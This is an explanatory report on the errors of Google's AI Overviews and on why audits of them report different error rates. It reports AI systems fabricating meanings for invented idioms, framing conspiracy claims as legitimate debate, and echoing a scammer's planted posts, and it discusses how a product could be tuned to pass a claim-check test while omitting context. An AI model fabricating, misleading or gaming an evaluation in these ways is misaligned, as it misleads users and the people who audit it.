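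In its March 2025 document on AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google repeats that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate, but warns that AI Mode may in rare cases "confidently present information that is inaccurate", which it says is commonly called hallucination. It lists misread web content and odd answers to unusual searches as separate problems. Yet both products use a customised Gemini model and take their information from Google's search results. If confidently presenting inaccurate information counts as hallucination, an AI Overview that recommends eating rocks has hallucinated too.

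### The invented idioms

In April 2025, people discovered that they could type a made-up phrase into Google with the word "meaning" after it and get an explanation as though it were a real saying. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which an AI Overview explained as a warning that you can't trick someone a second time. The software developer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got an explanation about well-intentioned people who can't stop a destructive event.

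Google used its 2024 explanation again for made-up idioms, in a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025). It said that for "nonsensical or 'false premise' searches", its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited content available and sometimes show an AI Overview to provide "helpful context". A false-premise search assumes something untrue, in this case that the phrase is an established saying. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* also attributes the failure to that assumption.

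Unlike the advice to eat rocks, which appeared on a web page, the invented idioms did not appear on any page. When Android Authority tried some invented phrases, the results page showed no matches for the exact words, but the AI Overview on the same page gave meanings for them. SAN searched for "milk the thunder" and got an explanation that cited an article on odd English phrases. The article explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but never mentioned milking thunder.

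The answer about "milk the thunder" claims that the phrase is an idiom and gives it a meaning. The claim that it is an idiom is false and has no source, which makes it a fabrication, something Google said AI Overviews generally don't produce. The meaning is an interpretation of the words and is hard to call true or false. A data void explains why the system had nothing to summarise, but not why it wrote a summary anyway.

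Google's use of "data void" obscures the difference between having only bad pages and having no pages. A model can produce a false answer by accurately copying a bad page, but when no pages exist, any false answer has to come from the model itself. Keeping satire out of the results would stop the model from copying it, but could make the model invent more because it would have even less to work from.

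A better answer to the badger query would have said that the phrase is not an established saying and then suggested what it might mean. Google now does something similar in some cases. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, shows an AI Overview that responds to random letters by suggesting that the user made a typo and asking what they meant. The reply is sensible, though no web result can support it. For another apparent typo with no matching pages, the AI Overview tried to give an answer.

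### Errors on ordinary questions

Other errors have involved ordinary queries. According to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026), Google's head of search confirmed that in May 2026 the AI Overview for "ignore" treated the word as a command instead of a word to define. This error fits Google's category of misread queries.

The Guardian collected misleading answers to health questions, including one that presented the Pap test as a screen for vaginal cancer, when it screens for cervical cancer. Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* quotes Google as saying its clinicians found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Google also objected that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, Search Engine Journal reported. When Tom's Guide repeated the cancer search, the AI Overview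 correctly distinguished the two cancers. Google may have fixed the answer, or the summary may simply have varied, since the Guardian had also found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times.

People often search for cancer symptoms, and good medical pages on them are plentiful. In its reply, Google referred to cases where AI Overviews "miss some context", a category that was not in the 2024 post, and did not call the queries uncommon. The phrase describes some errors well, but almost any misleading answer leaves out some context, so it does little to explain the cause.

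Research on conspiracy theories shows that the wording of a query can matter even when the topic is familiar. In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026) compared general queries with queries that used believers' language. They collected the first page of Google results for a week in January 2026. The queries covered "chemtrails", the belief that aircraft trails are part of a programme to modify the weather or climate, and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people regard as a plot to monitor and control residents.

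AI Overviews for the conspiratorial queries usually rejected the theories, though often with little more than a statement that they were misinformation. But 12.5% of the AI Overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The answer to "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" described critics' concerns about control as "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". A claim-by-claim check could find little that was false in that answer, since critics do have those concerns. The answer is flawed because it treats the concerns as reasonable without explaining what is wrong with them.

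Google told the researchers' publisher that AI Overviews, like traditional search, aim to match web content to the words of the query. The findings partly support this comparison, because ordinary search results for conspiratorial queries also included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories. Google's 2025 document had already acknowledged that AI Mode might respond differently to "Why is an iguana a good pet?" and "Why isn't an iguana a good pet?" But a summary has to combine the pages, unlike a list of links, which lets the reader see that they disagree.

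Golebiewski and boyd's definition helps here because it applies to search terms rather than whole subjects. The web has plenty of good material about 15-minute cities, but someone who searches for "15 minute city segregation", another of the researchers' examples, may mostly find pages by people who already believe the theory. Query fan-out might reduce the problem if one of the extra searches dropped the loaded word "segregation".

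Some false answers come from accurate pages. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls the cause entity conflation, in which a system merges facts about different people or organisations. For example, if one Peter Marsh runs a lawn-care company and another has a fraud conviction, a system might take the conviction from a reliable page about the second man and attribute it to the first. The query was clear and the information was available, so Google's 2024 categories cover this error only if "misinterpreting" a page includes mistaking whom it is about. An auditor checking the answer against its sources would catch the error if they noticed that the page described someone else.

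### Content that people plant to deceive

Google's 2024 post mentions people who typed nonsense to make AI Overviews fail. Publishers who deceive honest searchers are a more serious problem. In August 2026, federal prosecutors in Oregon announced charges against a man who had allegedly posed as a football player for the San Francisco 49ers. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that he and an accomplice took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women through fake investments.

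Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court documents, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player because of his false posts on social media. He also allegedly shared screenshots of an AI Overview that described him as a wide receiver for the team. If this account is right, the man had written the web pages that supported the AI Overview.

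This fits Google's idea of an information gap, since few independent pages discuss a man who is not famous. But "gap" suggests an accident, whereas Golebiewski and boyd call data voids "a security vulnerability" that people must manage systematically. According to *Data voids*, most voids can be harmless until something makes many people search for the same term, and manipulators sometimes hurry to fill them. A void about one person can do harm with far fewer searches if they come from the people he is trying to deceive.

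Filtering out nonsensical questions would not have helped the women, because their question was sensible. Before stating that someone plays for a team, a system could instead require a source independent of that person, such as the team's roster. Google has treated some planted content as spam. In May 2026 it clarified that its spam policies also apply to generative AI responses, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. But spam rules work best against pages that try to manipulate rankings, and a liar's social media profile may look much like anyone else's.

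| Case | Does a page support the claim? | Is it true? | Unusual query? | Little good information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rocks | Only if read literally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Glue on pizza | Only if read literally | No | No | No |
| "Milk the thunder" is an idiom | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Pap test screens for vaginal cancer | Not established | No | No | No |
| The man plays for the 49ers | Yes, his own posts | No | His name is, but checking who someone is isn't | Yes |

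Google's 2024 explanation accounts best for the rocks error and reasonably well for the false football player. It does not account for the idiom error, because the model made up the claim. Uncommon queries and data voids do not explain the glue or Pap test errors.

### Google's later wording

Google has kept much of its 2024 language. In a reply to AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*, it repeated that at the scale of the web "there are bound to be some oddities", and mentioned features that misinterpret web content or miss context. In September 2026, it used nearly the same words about the conspiracy research.

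In at least one statement, Google has set a lower standard for AI Overviews than it did in 2024. Google said then that it had built them to show only information backed up by top web results. In June 2026, after a Munich court held Google responsible for false AI answers, a spokesperson told Android Authority that AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". False information found on the web, such as the advice to eat rocks, would meet that standard.

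According to the November 2026 documentation, as Schwartz quotes it, the model writes a response from the search results and then links to pages that support the information. Google calls this step corroboration. Corroboration could catch an invented idiom if the system removed any claim it found no supporting page for, but it would not catch a false claim that a satirical or dishonest page supports. If the system only looked for the nearest match, it could produce links like the one in the "milk the thunder" answer.

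The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may have prompted the new document. Its *Publisher CR Notice* requires Google to explain publicly how it ensures and measures the factuality of its generative search features. A measurement would be more useful than another list of causes, because Google's categories do not show how many errors belong to each.

### Three meanings of "edge case"

Google ends its 2024 post by promising to strengthen its protections, "including for edge cases". An edge case can be an unusual query, a rare error or a situation the system wasn't designed for, and each needs a different fix.

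Google can detect an unusual query and show ordinary results instead of a summary. Few people will ever ask any one such question, so withholding its summary does little harm, but unusual queries may be common in total. Google intends AI Overviews for complex questions that used to take several searches, and it reported in its 2024 post that people now ask longer questions. Longer questions are less likely to have been typed before. If Google withheld a summary from every unusual query, it would exclude many of the searches it built AI Overviews to answer.

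An infrequent error can occur on a common query. A system might answer a question about liver tests correctly 99 times and get it wrong once, perhaps because it retrieved different pages. Filtering queries won't prevent this, and a tester who runs the search once will probably miss it. Engineers have to make retrieval and reading more reliable for all queries, then repeat the same searches many times to see whether the change worked. An unusual query can also fail nearly every time. The phrase "very uncommon queries" therefore describes how often people ask those questions, not how often the system gets them wrong.

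An error is outside the design when it comes from a situation the developers had not planned for. They can fix it by adding that situation to the design and the tests, after which similar errors no longer count as outside the design. Republished satire might have been such a situation in May 2024. By March 2025, Google had announced protections against satire, nonsensical searches and data voids, so the errors on invented idioms a month later were failures of existing protections. The glue answer was probably never outside the design, since Google valued forums as a source of first-hand advice. To prevent similar answers, Google had to change how much the system relied on forums for ordinary questions too.

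## Why audits of the same systems report different error rates

Two 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews report error rates for claims that differ by a factor of three, but they nearly agree about whole answers. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims failed a check against the pages the overviews cited. Oumi, a startup that ran a similar check for the New York Times, found that 33% failed. For whole answers, Xu and colleagues found full support for 42% of overviews, and Oumi found that 39% were both correct and fully supported. Most of the disagreement about claims probably comes from the queries each team used, the text it checked the answers against, and how much it counted as one claim.

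### Trending searches checked against whole pages

Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising searches. Their 55,393 searches produced 7,583 AI Overviews. More than half of these were about sport or entertainment, and only 74 were about health. A crawler saved the full text of each overview and the pages the overview cited.

A judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, about 13 per overview, and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited. Each claim got one of five labels.

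| Label | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement | 84.6% |
| Vague | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That end time, but for the 2025 ceremony | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | One page gives 2023, another gives 2024 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | Artemis II orbits the Moon | The spacecraft loops around the Moon without entering orbit | 2.7% |
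| Omitted | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count "clear" and "vague" claims as consistent with the sources and the rest as inconsistent, which gives the 11.0% failure rate. Like any check against sources, this is weak evidence of whether the claims are true. The line between passing and failing is also debatable. A stricter auditor could reasonably fail the claim about when the 2026 Oscars will end, since the source page is about a different year. Counting every vague claim as a failure would raise the rate to 15.4%.

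The judge is also told not to extract advice, instructions or recommendations to the reader, although such statements matter a great deal in search. This audit would therefore probably have dropped the suggestion to put glue on pizza before anyone checked it.

Of the 7,491 overviews, 41.9% had no inconsistent claims, 205 had support for fewer than half of their claims, and 64 had support for none.

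### The weather problem and the lower estimate

Some of the failures came from the audit's method. In the Climate category, only 48% of claims passed, mainly because of searches about the weather. Google took temperatures and wind speeds from live data feeds and cited weather sites that update constantly. The crawler often saved those pages hours or days later, after the numbers had changed, so the judge failed claims that may have been right when Google displayed them. Searches about school closures caused the same problem on a smaller scale.

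This makes the Climate figure unreliable but barely affects the total, because only 128 overviews were in that category. If they contained an average number of claims, excluding them would lower the overall failure rate from 11.0% to about 10.3%.

Missing sources could affect the failure rate much more. The crawler did not collect text from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of citations. Roughly 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the missing sources supported all of those claims, the failure rate would fall to about 5.3%.

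That estimate is too low by their own rules. If a news site contradicts a claim and a YouTube video supports it, the sources conflict, so the claim should move from "incorrect" to "ambiguous", which still counts as a failure. Excusing only the omitted claims gives a rate of about 6.7%. The true effect of the missing sources is presumably smaller, since they are unlikely to have supported every claim in question.

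### Oumi's test with SimpleQA

Oumi makes tools for building AI models, including HallOumi, a model that checks claims against sources. The New York Times came across HallOumi and then asked Oumi to examine AI Overviews. Webb (2026) describes the audit in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*.

The company typed SimpleQA's questions into Google, once in late 2025, when Gemini 2 powered the overviews, and again in early 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Software took a screenshot of each overview, converted it to text and collected the passages it cited. The company then used GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and an unreleased model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported its claims.

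Webb's main results for Gemini 3 cover 1,609 overviews:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

An overview counts as correct if it answers the question correctly, even if it also says something false. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the wrong date of death. It would pass if the question was about his age. The share of overviews with no false statements is therefore lower than the 91% accuracy rate if any of the correct answers included mistakes like this one.

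The cited passages supported 67% of the 4,876 claims in the 1,609 overviews. Support only weakly predicted whether an overview's main answer was right. The cited passages supported about 68% of claims in overviews with a correct main answer, compared with roughly half in those with an incorrect one.

Oumi calls an overview "trustworthy" if it is correct and fully supported. By that definition, 61% of the overviews were untrustworthy, not the 50% in Webb's headline. The same data could support a headline of 9%, 33% or 61%, depending on how the writer defines an error.

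### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes". In a fuller statement to Ortiz, quoted in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, the company objected that the benchmark was old and full of errors, that one AI had graded another, and that the questions did not reflect what people search for.

SimpleQA does contain errors, but OpenAI estimates that only about 3% of its questions are faulty. Webb replies that each Gemini model's scores on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, Google's cleaned-up version, are within about three percentage points of each other. He also asks whether an auditor should be expected to use a test written by the company it is auditing.

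This is a good answer to the claim that the benchmark is worthless, but an error of three percentage points matters more here than Webb implies. When overviews get 91% right, they appear to get 9% wrong, and an error of that size could account for a third of those apparent mistakes.

Google's point about the choice of questions is stronger. OpenAI selected SimpleQA's questions partly because its models got them wrong, and few people search for facts such as when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the objection was "somewhat valid", but defended testing the product through its ordinary search page because researchers have no better access to it. Oumi's results are good evidence that AI Overviews make mistakes on obscure factual questions, but they don't measure how often ordinary searches produce mistakes.

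### What the 37% and 56% are shares of

The Times reported that accuracy improved between the two rounds but sourcing got worse. According to the copy of its article in the Miami Herald, *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, "correct answers were ungrounded 37% of the time" in October and 56% in February. Search Engine Land and The Decoder, in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, repeated both figures as shares of correct answers.

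Webb's own breakdown suggests they are shares of all answers. It compares the two rounds on the 158 questions for which Oumi could reliably collect overviews and citations both times.

| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| The row above, as a share of correct answers | 42% | 60% |

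The first three rows add up to 100%, so 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, including incorrect ones. The last row gives the figures that match the press description. The mistake made Google's results look slightly better, but it doesn't change the reported finding that more than half of correct answers were ungrounded. On the larger set of 1,609 overviews, the share was 57%.

The small sample is a bigger concern. The rise in ungrounded answers was measured on 158 questions, though readers of the articles would naturally assume it was measured on all 4,326 searches they mention. The 19-point rise is probably real for these questions, but with the margin of error it could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 30 points. Accuracy on the same questions improved from 89% to 94%, which could be due to chance.

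The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Gemini 3, because overviews change even without a major upgrade. When Xu and colleagues got overviews for the same query on different days, the text was identical in 0.06% of comparisons and the set of cited links in 0.24%. Google could also have changed which passages its links highlight, which would alter Oumi's results even if the answers stayed equally faithful to the pages.

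### How one answer can fail at 11%, 33% and 100%

Consider this invented answer about lawns:

*Dandelions are perennials, have long taproots and regrow from root left in the soil. Corn gluten meal is a by-product of corn milling, contains nitrogen and kills established weeds. Crabgrass is an annual, sprouts in spring and dies at the first hard frost.*

Suppose the cited pages support every claim in the answer except that corn gluten meal kills established weeds. An auditor who checks each of the answer's nine facts separately reports a failure rate of 11%. One who checks each of its three sentences reports 33%, and one who gives a single verdict on the whole answer reports 100%.

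Something similar probably happened in the two audits. Xu and colleagues told their judge to put one fact in each claim and got about 13 claims per overview. Webb describes checking whether the sources support "each sentence", and Oumi got about three claims per overview. If each sentence contains three or four facts, and each fact has an independent 11% chance of failing, between 30% and 37% of sentences will fail. Claim size could therefore account for the whole difference between 11% and 33%. It may account for less, because failures often occur together and overviews on SimpleQA questions may be shorter.

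The audits also differ in the text they check claims against. Many links in AI Overviews point to a particular passage, which the browser highlights when the page opens. Oumi checked claims against those passages and included an overview only if all its links pointed to passages and Oumi could find the text. Xu and colleagues used the passages as extra context but checked claims against the full pages. If a link highlights a sentence about mowing height and the explanation about shade comes two paragraphs later, a claim about shade counts as supported under Xu and colleagues' method but not under Oumi's.

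Checking only the passage is a fair test of the evidence Google shows readers, but a less fair test of whether Gemini invented something, because the model may have read more than the passage. Webb acknowledges that Oumi could not see the text Google gave the model, and that this text may have included other parts of the page or sources the overview did not list.

The choice of queries probably widened the gap too. News sites publish many detailed pages about the Oscars, while an obscure SimpleQA fact may appear on only a few. Even within Xu and colleagues' audit, failure rates varied by topic, from about 5% for health to 14% for shopping, excluding Climate and searches for live information. Measuring how much each cause contributes would require running both methods on the same overviews.

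### From failed claims to failed answers

Audits with such different claim-level rates can have similar answer-level rates because their answers contain different numbers of claims. If each claim has an independent chance *p* of failing, an answer with *n* claims has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of no failures and a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of at least one. With 13 claims per answer and a failure rate of 11%, about 22% of answers (0.89¹³) would have no failures.

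| Claim-level failure rate | Predicted share fully supported, 3 claims | Predicted share fully supported, 13 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 11%, as in Xu and colleagues' audit | 70% | 22% |
| 33%, as in Oumi's audit | 30% | 0.5% |

Xu and colleagues' answers would score much better if each had only three claims, and almost none of Oumi's would pass if each had 13. The similarity between 42% and 39% is largely a coincidence, so it doesn't show that the two teams were measuring the same thing.

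In Xu and colleagues' audit, 41.9% of overviews were fully supported, almost twice the predicted 22%. Part of the difference arises because overviews vary in length, and shorter ones are more likely to have every claim supported. If half the overviews had 5 claims and half had 21, the average would still be 13, but the prediction would rise to 32%.

Failures also cluster in the same overviews. More than half of the claims failed in 205 of the 7,491 overviews. If every overview had 13 claims and failures were independent, only one or two overviews should have failed this badly. Some very short overviews would do so by chance, but probably far too few to explain the difference. In the weather searches, one out-of-date page can make every temperature and wind speed in an overview fail. A misread page or a mix-up between two people could also make many claims fail together.

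When errors cluster in the same answers, fewer users encounter one than the claim-level rate would suggest, but those who do are more likely to encounter several. A company that reports only the claim-level rate hides this pattern, while one that reports only the answer-level rate counts an answer with one faulty claim the same as an answer in which every claim is faulty. Auditors should publish both rates and the number of claims per answer.

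### How much to trust the judge models

Google's complaint about one AI grading another applies to Oumi, to Xu and colleagues, and to Google's own FACTS benchmark. People could not easily check 98,020 claims by hand, so it is more useful to ask how often the AI judge is wrong and whether its mistakes raise or lower the reported error rate.

False alarms inflate the reported error rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose 5% of claims truly lack support, and a judge catches 95% of those and wrongly fails 5% of the supported claims. The reported failure rate will be 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, nearly double the true rate. If 33% of claims lack support, the same judge will report about 35%.

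To test their judge, Xu and colleagues had two people re-label 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label. After the two resolved their disagreements, their labels matched the judge's on 98, including all 60 that the judge had marked as failing. False alarms therefore seem uncommon, at least when the crawler had saved the right pages.

Both mistakes were among the 40 passing verdicts, and in both the judge's rating was too favorable. Overall, 89% of claims passed, so if 5% of those should have failed, the failure rate would be about 15% instead of 11%. The two mistakes may not have affected the failure rate, since a claim rated "clear" that should have been "vague" still passes. But 40 verdicts are too few to measure how many unsupported claims the judge missed.

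The judge can also miss claims when it splits up an overview. In a sample of 100 overviews, it extracted 1,379 claims, of which only 24 broke the rules, but it left out 273 facts. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview of the 2026 NFL Draft that names ESPN, ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes as broadcasters. The judge extracted the last three but omitted ESPN. If the missing facts are unsupported as often as the extracted ones, the claim-level rate is unaffected, but the share of fully supported overviews is too high.

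In Oumi's smaller check, a person reviewed HallOumi's verdicts on 25 overviews, all of them accurate, and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. At Oumi's average of three claims per overview, that is roughly two mistakes in 75 claims. Webb names the accuracy judge as GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another. Oumi has not released HallOumi++, so outsiders cannot repeat the test with it.

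Even so, judge errors are unlikely to explain the gap between the audits. HallOumi++ would have had to wrongly mark about a quarter of the supported claims as unsupported to turn a true rate of 11% into 33%, and the hand check found nothing close to that many mistakes.

A judge's small errors affect the results for whole answers more than the results for single claims. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of good claims, and its errors are independent, it will fail about 9% of flawless answers with three claims and 33% of those with 13. A judge that is accurate enough to estimate a claim-level error rate may therefore be poor at deciding whether a long answer is flawless.

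### The EBU and BBC audit of news answers

In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by contrast, journalists read each response and judged it as a piece of news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the audit with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, in 14 languages.

The free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity were asked 30 questions in May and June 2025. The organisers chose the questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and did not try to make them difficult. They considered including Google's AI Overviews, but these often did not appear for questions about current news.

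In total, 271 journalists reviewed 2,709 responses to these questions without knowing which assistant had written each one. For each criterion, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

| Criterion | Responses with a significant issue | Range across broadcasters |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% to 51% |
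| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 8% to 40% |
| Context | 14% | 4% to 24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1% to 17% |
| Opinions or value judgements added to a broadcaster's content | 6% | 2% to 15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26% to 67% |

The 45% figure includes accurate responses with no links, though the press reported it widely, often as the share of answers that misrepresent the news. Counting only accuracy problems would lower it to 20%, and adding minor issues to the original count would raise it to 81%.

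Gemini's ranking depends on which errors are counted. It had significant issues in 76% of responses, about twice the rate of any other assistant. But according to the raw counts, it had the lowest rate of significant factual errors when quotations are excluded, at 14%, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. Its poor overall result came from sourcing, where 72% of its responses had significant issues. It gave no direct link in 42% of responses, and it often credited a broadcaster with information without linking to that broadcaster's work.

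The test may have encouraged this. Each prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed it only in wording, with phrases like "drawn from NPR sources". Attributing claims to a broadcaster when readers cannot trace them there is still a fault. But people rarely start a search with such an instruction, so the 72% rate probably overstates how often Gemini would do this in ordinary use.

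Human judges may also rate responses inconsistently. All the broadcasters used the same core questions and definitions, yet one found significant issues in 26% of responses and another in 67%. Part of the gap may arise because assistants perform worse in some languages or because some broadcasters' websites are harder to search. The EBU acknowledges that differences in how journalists applied the ratings probably contributed as well. Its quality checks concentrated on responses journalists had marked as having significant issues, so they were better at removing unfair criticism than at finding mistakes reviewers had missed.

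The reviewers also worked for organisations with an interest in how AI companies use their content. The report calls for publishers to have more control over that use, and the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada is among the organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between companies, but reviewers could still have judged all the assistants harshly.

The BBC had run a similar audit with responses from December 2024. The share of responses with significant issues fell from 51% in that audit to 37% by mid-2025, and problems with opinion presented as fact fell from 12% to 3%. Two changes make the improvement harder to interpret. The earlier test used paid versions of some assistants, which should have made progress harder to see, but the later questions included fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

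The figures are for older products, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The EBU was still citing them in July 2026, as Advanced Television reported in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). They are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current chatbots.

### The case for judging the whole answer

The best argument for the EBU's method is that an answer can mislead people even when each of its claims matches the sources. In one response, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers came from the source, but the researchers had investigated only 29 of the 219 recorded events in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The response suggests a share of 11%, while the source gives 86% of the cases studied. A judge checking for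 the two numbers in the source could easily pass the response.

Old pages cause a similar problem. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. The page supports the claim, so a simple source check would pass the answer, but a journalist could see that it was almost 20 years out of date.

Opinion is hard to check claim by claim for the same reason. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot answered that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. It presented this as fact, although the words came from an interview with a politician. In another answer, it drew on a radio debate about Chinese exports but reported only one side. Checking each claim can miss this kind of error because every sentence in a one-sided summary can be true.

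*Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the same pattern in chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement. The AI Overviews that treated claims about 15-minute cities as a legitimate debate had this fault, and neither Xu and colleagues' method nor Oumi's was designed to find it.

The main objection is that "sufficient context" has no clear reference standard. An auditor can point to the page that contradicts a claim, but two competent journalists may disagree about how much a reader needs to know about NATO. The broadcasters' rates for context problems ranged from 4% to 24%, and it is impossible to tell how much of that range is due to the assistants rather than the journalists' judgment.

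The two methods also favor different kinds of answer. Copilot had context problems in 23% of responses, compared with 13% for Gemini and about 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity. The Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested that this was because Copilot wrote the shortest answers. Short answers are more likely to pass a test that fails an answer for a single unsupported claim. A company that trained its product only for that test could make it look more reliable while leaving out what readers need to understand the answer.

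For news and health, where omissions can do serious harm, whole-answer review seems worth the cost, even though it is subjective. It would be more convincing if two reviewers from different organisations rated each response and the auditor published how often they agreed. Claim checks are better for tracking changes over time, because auditors can apply the same rules to thousands of answers. Readers need to know the definition and unit behind either kind of rate to interpret it.

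| Audit | What counts as a failure | Unit | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A cited page contradicts the claim | Claim | 2.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | The cited pages contradict the claim, conflict about it or omit it | Claim | 11.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | At least one such claim | AI Overview | 58.1% |
| Oumi | The overview answers the question incorrectly | AI Overview | 9% |
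| Oumi | The cited passages do not support the claim | Claim, probably a sentence | 33% |
| Oumi | An incorrect answer or any unsupported claim | AI Overview | 61% |
| EBU and BBC | A significant problem with accuracy | Chatbot response | 20% |
| EBU and BBC | A significant problem of any kind | Chatbot response | 45% |
| EBU and BBC | Any problem, including minor ones | Chatbot response | 81% |

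## How rare failures are measured

Oumi found a wrong main answer in 9% of AI Overviews, which is common enough to show up in a sample of a hundred. Some more serious errors may be far rarer. If 100 of a system's million answers recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, an auditor who checks a thousand answers would find none of them about nine times out of ten.

An average also doesn't show which questions a system gets wrong. Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions about weedkillers, and people ask each question equally often. The first system gets each question wrong one time in a thousand. The second is always right on 999 questions and always wrong on the other, which asks whether a particular product is safe for dogs. Both are 99.9% accurate, but every dog owner who asks the second system that question gets a wrong answer.

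### The rule of three

An auditor who finds no failures has not shown that there are none. Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the auditor checks *n* answers drawn independently at random. The chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% upper limit, the auditor finds the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3:

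**p ≈ 3/n**

If a sample of n answers contains no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 answers with no failures, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Finding no failures in all 7,583 AI Overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues would only rule out rates above about 1 in 2,500, and finding none in their 74 health overviews would only rule out rates above about 4%.

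Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 7 million takes 21 million answers with no failures. If one answer fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers checked, and the auditor needs about 33 million answers in total with no second failure. Estimating a rare rate takes even more answers than putting a limit on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes 10 million trials. By the same formula, a rate of 1 in 7 million would take 700 million.

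A judge model's false alarms can also far outnumber failures this rare. If 1 answer in 100,000 is dangerous and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, a million answers will include 10 dangerous ones and produce about 10,000 false alarms for people to review.

### Google's figure of one in 7 million

In its May 2024 post, Google reported a content policy violation on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that showed an AI Overview. The figure has some bearing on safety, because dangerous medical advice could count as a violation, but it would not normally include ordinary factual errors, such as the wrong date for a museum's opening.

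Google states the rate in terms of "unique queries". If it counts each query once, a harmful summary shown to a million people adds no more to the rate than one shown to a single person. Google introduces the figure while describing how it monitors feedback and external reports. If it found violations mainly through reports, the rate omits those that nobody reported. Google also doesn't say how many overviews it examined, and the rule of three can't be applied without that number.

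### Sampling, red-teaming and user reports

The most direct way to measure how often users encounter an error is to draw searches at random from real traffic and check the answers. Common searches then appear in the sample in proportion to how often people make them. Google tested AI Overviews before launch on samples of typical queries and on a proportion of live traffic, but its post gives no error rate from either test. Outsiders don't have the search logs. Xu and colleagues used trending searches instead, and warn that these may not represent Google's traffic as a whole, particularly rare, or "long-tail", queries. Random sampling also requires many checks to find rare failures, because almost every answer will be fine.

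Oversampling unusual queries finds more failures for the same effort. Suppose 1% of searches are unusual and fail 2% of the time, while the rest fail 0.01% of the time. A random sample of 10,000 searches should contain about three failures. If the auditor takes 5,000 searches from each group instead, the sample should contain about 100. The raw failure rate is then about 1%, which is more than 30 times too high, so the auditor has to weight each group by its share of real traffic:

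**1% × 2% + 99% × 0.01% = 0.03%**

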